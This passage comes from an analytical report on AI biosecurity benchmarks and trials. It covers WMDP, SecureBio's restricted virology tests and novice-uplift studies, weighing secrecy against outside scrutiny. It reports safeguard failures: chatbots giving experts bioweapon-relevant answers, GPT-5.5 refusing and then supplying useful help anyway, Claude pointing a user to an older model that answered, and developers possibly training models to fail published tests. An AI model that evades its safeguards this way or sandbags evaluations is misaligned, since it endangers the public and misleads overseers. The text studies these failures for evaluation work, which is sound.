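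Other researchers can still apply the same unlearning method to the same models and measure what else it removes. Li and colleagues reported that Zephyr's score on a public exam in ordinary virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the method also erased harmless knowledge. A developer that relied on it might make a model less useful to medical researchers.

One part of the project, a collection of papers that helped the team write the questions, is not freely available. Researchers use it in unlearning experiments on biology. Applicants for access are asked on a SecureBio request form to name their institutions and collaborators and to agree not to pass the collection on. The papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the danger presumably lies in the selection, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

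### The objection that WMDP is a textbook quiz

Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions tested hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way, as a science quiz would. They suggested this was because Li and colleagues had designed the test to support unlearning, not to measure practical laboratory skill. By June 2025 the test was also largely saturated, meaning leading models scored too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. GPT-4 had already scored 81.6% on the biology questions in the original paper.

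Saturation is a particular problem for this test because its low scores are more informative than its high ones. Li and colleagues wrote that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. Once every leading model scores highly, WMDP can no longer be used to rule out any of them as a misuse risk. It can still show whether an unlearning method has removed textbook facts, which was one of its original purposes.

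LAB-Bench, another public benchmark, has a similar weakness. The research organization FutureHouse built it to test whether AI systems could assist with biology research, including work with DNA sequences, figures and protocols. For the ProtocolQA section, FutureHouse inserted errors into published protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that these errors resembled those in real laboratories, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. LAB-Bench was largely saturated by mid-2025 as well.

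*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, reports that models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on corresponding parts of the original. It attributes the gap to more realistic tasks and to open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. High scores on LAB-Bench therefore depended partly on its question format.

Critics could make these objections because they could read the questions. Anyone who disagrees with Ho and Berg about WMDP can look through it for questions that require more than recall. Readers of a VCT score can't check the test this way because access to its questions is restricted.

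### How SecureBio built the virology test

The VCT, which Götting and colleagues described in a 2025 paper, measures how well a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and they averaged almost six years.

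Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web access and dropped those they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. A model can answer them in its own words or by choosing from a list.

SecureBio left out general laboratory methods, along with a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The test covers only techniques that are standard in beneficial research. It measures a kind of help that would be useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers, and SecureBio stresses that the test does not measure hazard as such.

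A question passed SecureBio's review only if non-experts could not find the answer online. Even if the techniques are standard, publishing the answer key would therefore put hundreds of pieces of hard-to-find practical advice on the internet. It would also make the test unreliable for later models, which could learn the answers in training.

To set a baseline, SecureBio gave each expert questions from the areas where they claimed expertise. The experts could use the internet and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts and scored 43.8% on the full test.

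Strict scoring helps explain why specialists working in their own fields averaged only 22.1%. A question can have several correct choices, and an answer earns credit only if it identifies all of them. Suppose each question listed five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time. The expert would get all five right only 22% of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). A model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would score 44%. On these assumptions, o3 would need only an 11-point advantage on individual statements to double the experts' score.

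Some of the low scores may also come from disputed answers. Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. It also found a few cases in which models' answers consistently differed from the key, and either could be wrong. Virologists with access to the questions could investigate these cases, but other readers have to rely on SecureBio's account.

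### Who can obtain the questions

AI developers are the main group with access. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test, quotes a statement in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the Frontier Model Forum shares the VCT across major laboratories. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers. Study participants can see some questions too. The trial described in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used the VCT and other confidential tests, and participants had to agree not to share them.

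Under SecureBio's published principles, companies may not train models on any part of its tests. When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and scoring information and reports only overall scores, so that the developer cannot improve its model on particular questions. It also keeps some questions from everyone outside the organization. The principles do not explain how an independent critic could apply to read the VCT, or who would qualify.

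Outsiders can read how SecureBio built the test, how large it is and how the experts scored. They can also see models' scores on a public dashboard, which SecureBio says covers nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio uses identical configurations for its tests, so the dashboard's scores allow fairer comparisons between models than scores from separate company reports.

Results for each question would be more useful for reanalysis than overall scores, even if SecureBio identified the questions only by number. Outsiders could then see whether every model failed the same questions. But a developer that already had the questions could compare its model's answers with the results and work out much of the answer key. Publishing numbered results is therefore riskier for a reusable benchmark than for the gates in Anthropic's virus trial.

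Scores on the VCT have risen steadily. TakeoverBench lists 35% for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, 44% for o3 in April 2025 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest result the organization had recorded. It outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio also ran the VCT on a later OpenAI model, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

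SecureBio reported the GPT-5.5 result as 52.0% ± 0.3%, after running the test at least ten times. That margin probably describes how much the score varied between runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all the problems a virologist might face, the margin of error is about five percentage points, and reducing it would require more questions rather than more runs.

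### One correct answer or all of them

OpenAI's report on o3, by contrast, shows no progress from o1 to o3 on the virology test, with both models scoring 59%. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct choice for each question. SecureBio later recommended requiring all the correct choices, and in that format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

| Format | o1 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
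| Pick one correct choice | 59% | 59% | 0 points |
| Identify all correct choices | 35% | 44% | 9 points |

The second row shows a clear improvement from o3's predecessor to o3. With 322 questions, two equally good models would rarely differ by nine points by chance. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that o3 was no better than its predecessor at this kind of work.

Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score available in the easier format. A model with partial knowledge can often recognize one correct statement, but it needs fuller knowledge to judge the whole list. If both models recognized one correct statement wherever they had some relevant knowledge, o3's greater knowledge would raise its score only in the harder format.

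The format also affects comparisons with people. The experts scored 22.1% on the harder version, where o1 scored about 1.6 times as high and o3 about twice as high. Comparing the experts' score with the models' 59% on the easier version would make both models appear to have scored almost three times as high as the experts.

The answer format may not explain the whole difference between the rows. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions. OpenAI and SecureBio may also have used different prompts or settings. Someone with the questions could settle this by running both models in both formats on the same set. Anyone else has to rely on the developer to describe every choice, and OpenAI stated the format but did not explain how it might have affected the result.

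### Images, versions and refusals

OpenAI's gpt-oss models cannot process images, so the company's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) tested them and their competitors on the 101 text-only questions. This made the comparison fair, but a score near 50% on 101 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A text-only score also does not show how a model would handle photographs of failed experiments, which make up much of the full test.

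The test has also changed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's report on o3 both used the early variant that Reed and colleagues describe, so their scores are not directly comparable with scores on the final 322 questions. A public benchmark can also change, but anyone with both versions could run a model on each and measure the effect.

When a model refuses to answer a question about a dangerous virus, the tester also has to choose whether to count the refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out of the score. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows that this choice can change which model scores higher. On World Class Bio, a restricted test of 96 questions about very rare expertise, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%. If refusals counted as wrong answers,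 GPT-5.4's score would fall to about 48%, below GPT-5.5's.

Both methods are reasonable, but they measure different things. Counting refusals as failures estimates how much help a user would get from the model as tested. Leaving them out comes closer to measuring what the model could do without its safeguards, although it can mislead if the model refuses mainly the hardest questions. On another restricted test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. Readers cannot judge that comparison without knowing which questions Claude Opus 4 answered. SecureBio helps by reporting the refusal rates and marking the affected results on its charts.

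### Leakage into training data

WMDP has been online since 2024, so its questions and answers may have entered later models' training data. A model that memorized the answers would score well without necessarily understanding the subject, and its developer might not know it had memorized them.

A public test of dangerous knowledge can also give misleadingly low scores. Because a low score makes a model look safer, a developer could train it to fail the published questions while leaving related knowledge intact. Li and colleagues chose an unlearning method that did not need the questions, but others could still train on the public file. SecureBio reports only overall scores, which makes it harder to train a model to fail or pass particular questions.

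Testers can look for leaks with marker strings, often called canary strings. A marker string is a long, random sequence of characters that the test's owner puts in every copy of the file. Because the sequence would not occur by chance, finding it on a website shows that someone has posted a copy. A developer can also search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. SecureBio adds these strings to its tests and checks for questions that have become public. The method fails if someone copies a question without the string or rewords it.

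A held-out subset can reveal leaks that marker strings miss. The owner keeps some questions completely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on the questions it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them during training. SecureBio makes this comparison for its tests, but its principles do not give the size of the held-out sets.

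Small question sets can produce large score differences by chance. If an owner shares 200 questions and holds out 100, a model that has seen neither set could still score up to about 12 points higher on one than on the other. The two sets may also differ in difficulty. The owner can allow for a difference in difficulty by testing an older model that was trained before the questions existed. If the older model shows no gap and the new one shows a gap of 20 points, leakage is the likely explanation.

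WMDP's 122 private biology questions could serve the same purpose. In 2024, Li and colleagues used them to test whether results carried over to more hazardous knowledge, and found similar scores on the public and private sets. If a current model did much better on the public questions, that would suggest it had learned the published answers. Only the people who hold the private set can run this check.

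Models with web access can also look up answers during a test. For TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, experts supplied protocols that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that OpenAI also blocked models from visiting certain websites. Using protocols that are not online protects the test better than using published ones, as LAB-Bench does, but outsiders cannot confirm that the protocols are absent from the internet unless they can read them.

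OpenAI makes a similar claim about a private test of practical knowledge that it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company calls the questions uncontaminated because it created them in-house and never published them. A leak through the web is therefore unlikely, but the company's own records of earlier tests could still have entered its training data. OpenAI could check this and report the result without revealing any questions. The card also gives the kind of human scores that Righetti had wanted for an earlier test. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, and a PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. All the models in the card scored between those two figures or matched the higher one.

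### What each design lets outsiders check

| Check | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Anyone can produce results for each question | Outsiders have overall scores only |
| Validity review | Anyone can read the public questions | Requires access to the questions |
| Rescoring | Anyone can mark saved answers against the key | Requires the answers and the key |
| Replication | Anyone with access to a model can rerun it | Possible for SecureBio and developers with access |

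WMDP is much easier to check, but Ho and Berg considered the VCT substantially more informative about real biological risk because it tests practical knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. Their judgment is persuasive, since SecureBio removed the questions that a web search could answer and gave experts the same kind of test as the models. But the judgment still depends largely on SecureBio's description of questions that most readers will never see.

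That dependence would matter less if several independent groups had reviewed the VCT and published their conclusions. AI companies that use the test can find faults in it, but they have a stake in the results, and the conditions of access may limit what they can say. SecureBio has a stake too, because it licenses its tests and assesses models for developers. An independent panel of virologists could answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the key, then publish how often their answers matched it. This would reveal little about the questions and would show whether the experts' low average reflects hard questions or a doubtful key.

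Outsiders could also use a public test as an approximate check on new models if it ranked models in nearly the same order as a restricted test. To find out whether it does, researchers could run many models on WMDP or LABBench2 and compare the results with the VCT scores on SecureBio's dashboard. WMDP is probably too saturated for this, but LABBench2 leaves more room for models to differ. Researchers would need to update the comparison regularly, because leakage could raise scores on the public test without improving practical ability.

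### Newer tests from 2025 and 2026

As models began to outscore experts on the VCT, SecureBio added other restricted tests. Mueller and Donoughe list three non-public question sets: World Class Bio, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The molecular biology test covers common laboratory methods that the VCT leaves out. The human pathogen test is more closely related to the misuse people fear because it focuses on viruses that an expert panel considered especially concerning.

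| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with selected human viruses | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Very rare expert knowledge, with open answers | 53.2% |

SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 ranked above all the human experts on each of these tests, except for one expert on World Class Bio who had answered only two questions. A person can easily get two questions right or wrong by luck, so a claim that a model outperforms all experts is more informative if the report also states how many questions each expert answered.

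SecureBio has also developed tests in which models carry out tasks instead of answering questions. ABC-Bench has three tasks that involve DNA design and laboratory software, and ABLE has nine in which models design proteins using specialized biological models. Refusals made GPT-5.5's ABLE results hard to interpret. The model sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative and then gave information that would have helped with the original request. An automatic count of refusals would have made GPT-5.5 look safer than it was, and only someone reading the transcripts could discover this.

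A different kind of test measures whether models refuse the right requests. *BioTIER* (2026) argues that most existing benchmarks do not separate catastrophic risks from ordinary research with both beneficial and harmful uses, and that many are small or narrow. SecureBio's version has 542 prompts, divided into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. A developer could use it to find both filters that block harmless biology and safeguards that let dangerous requests through.

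When SecureBio redacts its own reports, it also uses the list of prompts that models should refuse. It withholds material that the list covers or that outside experts and officials consider hazardous, and it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Because the rule is written down, a reviewer with the list and an unredacted report could check whether each hazard-based omission followed it, without having to judge the danger of every passage from scratch.

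None of these tests settles how much a higher score increases the danger outside the laboratory. Mueller and Donoughe call this an open question and made it a priority for SecureBio's work in 2026.

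## Two 2026 trials with novices and what each made public

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether AI models that do well on biology questions also help people with little training in biology. One used harmless materials in a laboratory, so its organizers could publish the tasks. The other was done on computers and relied mainly on restricted questions. Models made no clear difference to the main result in the laboratory, but they more than tripled novices' accuracy on the computer tasks.

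### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The organizers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

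Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks because they resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial does not cause disease, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that it cannot replicate on its own and is generally simpler to build than influenza.

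The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes were too few to measure a difference precisely. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

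Active Site had chosen the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would succeed. It expected 53% of the internet-only group to grow cells, close to the 55% who did. But it expected about 59% of that group to assemble the DNA correctly, and only 18% did so. It also expected 42% to produce the virus, and only 12% did.

The secondary results lean towards a small benefit. The group with AI models had a higher success rate on every task except assembling DNA, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the AI models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures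 but were associated with a modest benefit. The modest benefit is plausible but less certain than the first conclusion, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

### What outsiders can check

| Material | Availability |
|---|---|
| Tasks and success criteria | In the paper, with the steps used to track progress |
| Preregistration appendix and analysis plan | Public |
| Code for the analysis and the random assignment | Public, with instructions for reproducing the analysis |
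| Results | Counts or percentages for each group, task and step |
| Individual participants' outcomes | Not mentioned in the data and code statements |
| Chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks | Summarized in part; not mentioned in the data and code statements |

The paper describes no redactions and does not offer further material on request, so it is unclear whether an outsider could obtain the individual records. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorized it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had one representative on that board. Hong and colleagues disclose this and say that funders had no authority over the trial's design.

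Readers can reanalyze the main result using only the four group numbers, which give the same p-value of 0.76 that the paper reports. In the virus task, 14 people with models met the criterion for full success, but only ten reached the intermediate milestone. The milestone and the final criterion relied on different measurements, and Active Site lowered the final criterion fivefold after the trial because participants had worked with small amounts of starting material. Readers cannot tell from the group counts how many people would have met the original criterion. They would need the individual measurements, which would not help an attacker.

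A validity reviewer can read the tasks and list what they leave out. Hong and colleagues list some of these omissions themselves: participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, the DNA task was simpler than real work of its kind, and nobody carried one product through from start to finish.

Rescoring matters less here than in a planning study because instruments produced most of the results. Staff mixed samples from both groups before testing them and did not know who had used a model. Access to the transcripts matters more. Hong and colleagues report that models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and a second reader might want to check whether better questions would have produced correct answers. Transcripts about harmless tasks should be much safer to share than those from a weapons-planning trial, though someone would have to remove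 personal details and check for requests that strayed from those tasks.

Replication is possible in principle but slow. In a personal post on METR's website, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check the faster benchmark tests that developers run on each model. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. A new team would not need to obtain a secret test, but it would also need the developers' cooperation to switch off the safety classifiers.

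### What preregistration adds when the materials are secret

Active Site registered its main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before participants started work. It registered the full analysis plan later, but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had used a model. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). If the team had not registered a main outcome, it could have made this result its headline and reported that AI significantly improves novices' laboratory skills. Readers can see from the registration that the cell result is secondary.

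The records also show that, besides lowering the criterion for the virus task, the team replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. It made both changes before unblinding, so it could not have chosen them to favor one group.

A developer could get most of this protection while keeping its rubric secret. Before its virus trial, Anthropic could have registered the main outcome (the average number of critical failures across 18 numbered gates), the number of participants, the statistical test and the result that would count as dangerous. None of this would reveal what any gate tests, and a published checksum of the rubric could later show that nobody had changed it.

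Preregistration does not show that the tasks were suitable. A team could register a rubric that mostly rewards textbook facts, hide participants' groups from the graders, follow its plan exactly, and still produce sound statistics about the wrong skill. Any biologist can judge whether a public task was a sensible choice, but readers need someone independent to judge a secret one. Preregistration also does not guarantee that a study is large enough. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

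### Forecasts made before the results

Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions before the results came out, because surprising results are easy to call obvious afterward. The institute surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of 12% success with only the internet and 27% with models. The virologists were furthest from the actual figures, with median forecasts of 30% and 40% respectively.

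The forecasts also give a rough idea of what the proxy result means for real danger. Before learning the results, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would think if a repeat of the trial, which used harmless tasks, found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them. The median estimate then rose to 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

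These forecasts are informed opinion, and many of the forecasters had just misjudged the trial. Still, the forecasts make explicit an assumption that developers usually leave unstated when they infer a level of risk from a test score. They depended on openness, because forecasters need to know what the tasks are. Developers could collect similar forecasts for a secret test only from people cleared to read it.

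### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a 57-person trial by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI. Ten people, mostly from outside the sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer coding and design tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to use either AI models or only the internet. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

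The tasks came from eight benchmarks, including SecureBio's restricted tests of virology, molecular biology and human pathogens. Only LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, had public answers. Participants had internet access as part of the experiment, and a few found the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

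Across the benchmarks, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the 22.2% average of SecureBio's experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that many participants did not make full use of the models.

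Several features of the design probably enlarged the gap. The virology test excludes questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so novices with only the internet were bound to score badly. Most of the people answering written questions were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist without a model on a question that looked hopeless. Only ten people answered the written questions, so a few unusual participants could affect the results on six of the eight benchmarks. Access to a model probably still helped to some degree, because the gap was large and appeared on seven of the eight.

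The exception was a long virology task, on which people without models scored 58% and people with them 53%. The researchers had given participants a key paper, which may have made a model less useful. They had also accidentally left out an instruction that three of the ten grading criteria in one part depended on. They therefore graded people on seven criteria in that part and models on ten, and warned that the scores were not strictly comparable. The researchers reported this mistake themselves, and nobody without the restricted rubric could otherwise have found it.

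### A safeguards claim and its critics

The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. Readers can find two problems with this figure without any restricted material. First, the paper says its table of participants' behavior covers 57 people, but no group of 57 or fewer could produce all the percentages listed for those with models. The percentages do fit a group of 77, so the researchers may have counted some people several times, perhaps once for each benchmark. Second, the 89.6% are participants in whose notes a language model found no complaints about refusals. Participants did not rate the difficulty themselves, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

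*Novice Uplift?*, an unsigned blog post drafted with the help of AI chatbots, also objects that the long virology task was the only one likely to trigger safeguards, so the lack of complaints about other tasks was to be expected. It correctly points out that 17% accuracy is still low. The claim about safeguards is harder to assess because the critic, like most readers, had only descriptions of the questions. But GPT-5.4 later refused some questions in World Class Bio, another test used in the trial, so at least one other set can trigger refusals. The platform logged participants' messages to nearly all the models, so the researchers could count the refusals on each benchmark and publish the totals without revealing any questions.

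The researchers acknowledged that their headline result could be an attention hazard, because people without training might learn from it that models can replace some expertise. They published it anyway, arguing that withholding it would hide a rapidly changing risk from the people who have to prepare for it. They say they left out operational detail and reported combined results. Avoiding operational detail is a good reason to withhold the restricted questions and their answers, but it does not explain why the paper shows individual participants' scores only as points in charts. A table of each participant's anonymous scores would let statisticians check much more easily how far the result depends on a few of the ten participants. The paper also mentions no preregistration, which would have been easy and safe, and would have shown whether the researchers chose their main measure in advance.

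### Proxy tasks as an alternative to redaction

| Check | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Main test reproducible from public counts; analysis plan and code public | Limited to averages, other summaries and charts of individual scores |
| Validity review | Anyone can read the tasks and criteria | Open for two of the eight benchmarks; the rest require access |
| Rescoring | Requires instrument files and samples' records | Requires participants' answers and restricted keys |
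| Replication | Requires a laboratory, staff and models without classifiers | Requires the restricted questions |

Active Site avoided most of the need for redaction by choosing tasks that were safe to describe. But anyone who uses its result has to infer how success with a harmless virus relates to success with a dangerous one, and could err in either direction. A real attacker would have to find materials, equip a laboratory and probably work with a more difficult virus, all of which would make success rarer than in the trial. An attacker might also have more than eight weeks, or more skill with AI, which would make success more likely. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result, which covers only models from mid-2025, as a worst case.

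A test with restricted questions still measures the risk of misuse only indirectly. The human pathogen test is closer in subject to the feared misuse than laboratory work with a harmless virus, but participants choose correct statements from a list, which is further from making anything. The Scale AI and SecureBio trial suggests that models can supply much of the knowledge a novice lacks, while the Active Site trial suggests that this knowledge was often not enough at the bench. Readers can examine the weak points of the laboratory inference themselves, but for most of the computer tasks they have to rely on the test owner's description of what the questions demand.

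Open proxy studies can be smaller than Active Site's. *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* describes a pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Hong and colleagues place it among a handful of earlier hands-on studies that had ten or fewer participants, were short, or both. A pilot can show whether novices understand the instructions and whether the measurements work, but it can rarely estimate uplift. If 6% of novices can complete a task, there is a better than even chance that none of the ten in a study will succeed.

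Public designs also make it easier to see what nobody has tested. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia post comparing the two trials, describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The manual skills that held back Active Site's participants would then matter much less. Researchers could test this with a harmless product too, by asking novices to order it from an automated laboratory and checking whether they receive the right one.

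## Chatbot conversations as evidence in 2026

Two prominent warnings in 2026 relied on conversations with chatbots instead of experiments. In April, scientists who test models for AI companies described or showed their own conversations to the New York Times. In September, Anthropic published an account of conversations that other scientists had with Claude.

### The transcripts shown to the New York Times

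The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts gave the newspaper. Several came from Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who warned in 2018 about irreversible releases of information and who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. In his chats, ChatGPT discussed dispersing material from the air, Google's Gemini ranked livestock diseases by economic damage, and Claude gave a recipe for a toxin to sterilize rodents. He withheld other chats he considered too dangerous to share.

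David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had the most alarming conversation, with an unreleased chatbot that an AI company had hired him to test. He told the newspaper that it had explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and had planned an attack on a transit system, answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. The reporters do not make clear whether they read the transcript.

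Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen and other specifics, for fear of inspiring an attack. He declined to name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker, which left that decision to the company. The company added some safeguards after his test, but he thought them insufficient. Naming the chatbot might therefore have pointed attackers to a weak product, but it would also have let other experts test whether the new safeguards worked.

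The article gave readers paraphrases and a few quoted phrases, and the paraphrases are hard to evaluate. Early on, the reporters write that ChatGPT explained how to spread "biological payloads" over an American city. Later they describe what appears to be the same chat in more detail. ChatGPT warned Esvelt repeatedly, declined to model the dispersal of biological material, and then modelled how pollen would drift over a large city. Someone with the transcript could judge how much of that calculation would apply to a weapon.

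The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. In this way, people outside the companies gave the transcripts a form of validity review. But the reporters quote only individual remarks and give no common rating scale, so readers can't tell how much the seven experts agreed.

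### The companies' replies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all replied that the chats lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Google added that its own biologists had found the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model, to be harmless and based on public information. SFist, a local news site, later reported that all three companies had argued that the information was public. In the original article, OpenAI made that argument only about a separate case in India, where police accused a physician of seeking chatbot advice while trying to extract a toxin.

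Google made two claims in its reply that need different evidence. It could show that the information was public by giving the seven reviewers a source for each step. That would not prove the chats were harmless, since a chatbot may save an attacker the work of finding and ordering the steps. Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. An anonymous scientist had made one of these requests, asking for a protocol for a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He thought the answer was partly wrong but would still significantly help someone with bad intentions. Blocking the request is not an admission that he was right, because a company may block harmless answers out of caution, as Anthropic said it does.

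None of the published replies includes the companies' technical assessments, so the public is left with experts on each side who disagree about text it cannot read. Both sides also have interests in the dispute. The companies want their products to look safe, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.

The transcripts are better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. One dangerous answer shows that a safeguard can fail. The transcripts don't show how often this happens, because the article doesn't give the number of attempts the experts made, and a tester who gets one alarming answer in every hundred tries can still collect a dozen. The reporters checked some of the claims about safeguards themselves. They got ChatGPT to discuss a lethal virus when it should have refused. They also asked Claude about a crop disease, a topic that Esvelt said Anthropic had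 since blocked. Claude refused and suggested switching to an older model, which answered in detail. Anthropic replied that this was intentional, because older models are less likely to give harmful information.

The experts had no comparison group for measuring uplift. Esvelt and Relman also knew what to ask, so their results are weak evidence of what a novice would get. As a modest test, another biologist could have answered the same questions with a search engine, and the seven reviewers could have rated both sets of answers without knowing which came from a chatbot.

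### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers many kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

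| Subject | The scientists' work | What Claude did | Main grounds for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Funding application to study changes that help the virus spread and evade immunity | A classifier blocked the application; Claude later helped edit related research documents | Military research institute; platform built to evade regional blocks |
| Avian influenza | Planned experiments on adaptation to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing for weeks, using two weaker models | Pandemic potential; probable access to virus samples; hidden location |
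| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | Funding application to study genes that disable immune defences | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour | State-linked laboratory; anonymous reseller account |
| Venoms | Database and design software, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Helped build both | Some compounds cause paralysis; state support |
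| Toxins | Redesign of toxins by computer | Helped with the research and progress reports | User asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague; national research programme |

Headlines saying Anthropic "blocked" these scientists need some qualification. Its classifier stopped the chikungunya application and kept the influenza researcher on weaker models, but it did not stop the orthopoxvirus application. The venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unimpeded, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic banned accounts after investigating, but the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case was back within days.

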